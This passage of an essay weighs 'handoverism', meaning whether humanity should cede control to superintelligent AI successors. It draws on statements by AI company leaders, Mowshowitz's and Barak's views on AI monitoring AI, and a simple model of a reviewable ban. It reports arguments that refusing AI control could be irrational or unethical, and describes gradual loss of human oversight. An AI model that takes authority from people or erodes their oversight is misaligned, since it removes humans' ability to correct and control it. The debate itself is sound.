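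Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

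The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't fully support handing control of civilisation to AI. Researchers can compare millions of journeys by human drivers with millions by self-driving cars, and a city that regrets allowing the cars can take them off the road. Nobody can run a civilisation a million times to see how often it goes wrong, and people who had fully handed over control might be unable to take it back.

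Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its reporting.

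Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's reply matches what he has consistently said in public. All of these companies have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do if a system seemed ready to take charge.

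Amodei's principle goes further than a demand for safety. He said people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. If he means this literally, no proof that an AI would govern well could justify letting it govern, and humanity should permanently refuse that kind of successor. A vote to hand over power permanently might not justify it either. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom doesn't let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up, and such a vote looks similar. A vote to lend power that people could later take back would avoid Mill's objection, but an AI that people could dismiss at will would not really be their successor.

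All three executives want to build superintelligence and keep it under human control. Such a system would not be a successor, so their position is in effect a middle course between building successors and giving up the technology.

As far as Mowshowitz can tell, every suggested alternative to handing control to AI either involves something worse or would quickly fall apart. The only plan he knows that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed is not building superintelligent AI. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep humans in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor other AI systems and stay ahead of them. The proposal would require a limit on the speed of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

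People might also lose control without deciding to, by giving AI one task after another because it does each one better, until they no longer understand the systems that run their economy. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government gives little protection against this, because governing consists largely of tasks. If Mowshowitz is right, people determined never to have AI successors would also have to give up superintelligent tools and many of the benefits the executives promise.

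### "Not now", with a review

A ban that people could review would satisfy most of the arguments against building successors. Joy and Sharpe want humanity to avoid a technology it can't control, and the appeal to consent requires that the public be able to say no. A ban that lasts until a later generation has good reason to lift it meets both demands. Unlike a permanent ban, it also lets people act on what they learn later.

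The disadvantage is that reviewers can make mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that they eventually approve good successors, and *b* the chance that they approve ones that destroy everything. Compared with never building, a correct approval gains 1 − *v* and a mistaken one loses *v*. A reviewable ban is therefore better than a permanent one when

*a*(1 − *v*) > *bv*

If a human future is worth half as much as the best future with successors, correct approvals only have to be more likely than mistaken ones, but if it is worth nine-tenths as much, they have to be more than nine times as likely. On the total view, a human future is worth close to nothing by comparison, so almost any chance of a correct approval is enough. But if a mistake could lead to an outcome 100 times as bad as the best future is good, correct approvals would have to be about 200 times as likely as mistaken ones, even if a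 human future is worth only half as much as the best one. People who think the human future is already nearly as good as possible, or who fear something far worse than extinction, have a coherent reason to prefer a ban that nobody can lift.

Frequent reviews make mistakes more likely. If each review had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous design, holding one every ten years would create about an 18 per cent chance of such a mistake within a century. It would be safer to hold a review only when researchers had important new evidence, and to keep the ban in place unless the reviewers decided to end it.

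A rule can last a long time even if it is open to review. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit became law in 1990 and held for more than three decades, although Parliament could have changed it at any time. But the pressure to relax such a rule grows once there is something to gain by breaking it. In 2021, after scientists had learned to keep embryos alive for longer, the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped treating 14 days as an absolute limit.

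McKibben would still lose something under a ban that is repeatedly reviewed. He wants people to say "enough" and mean it, and a society that keeps asking whether it is time to build successors hasn't done that. Companies would keep preparing for the ban to end, and parents would not know whether their grandchildren would grow up in a human world. But people who share his view could vote against successors at every review and persuade their children to do the same. A permanent ban would give them only the added power to overrule descendants who had heard their reasons and disagreed.
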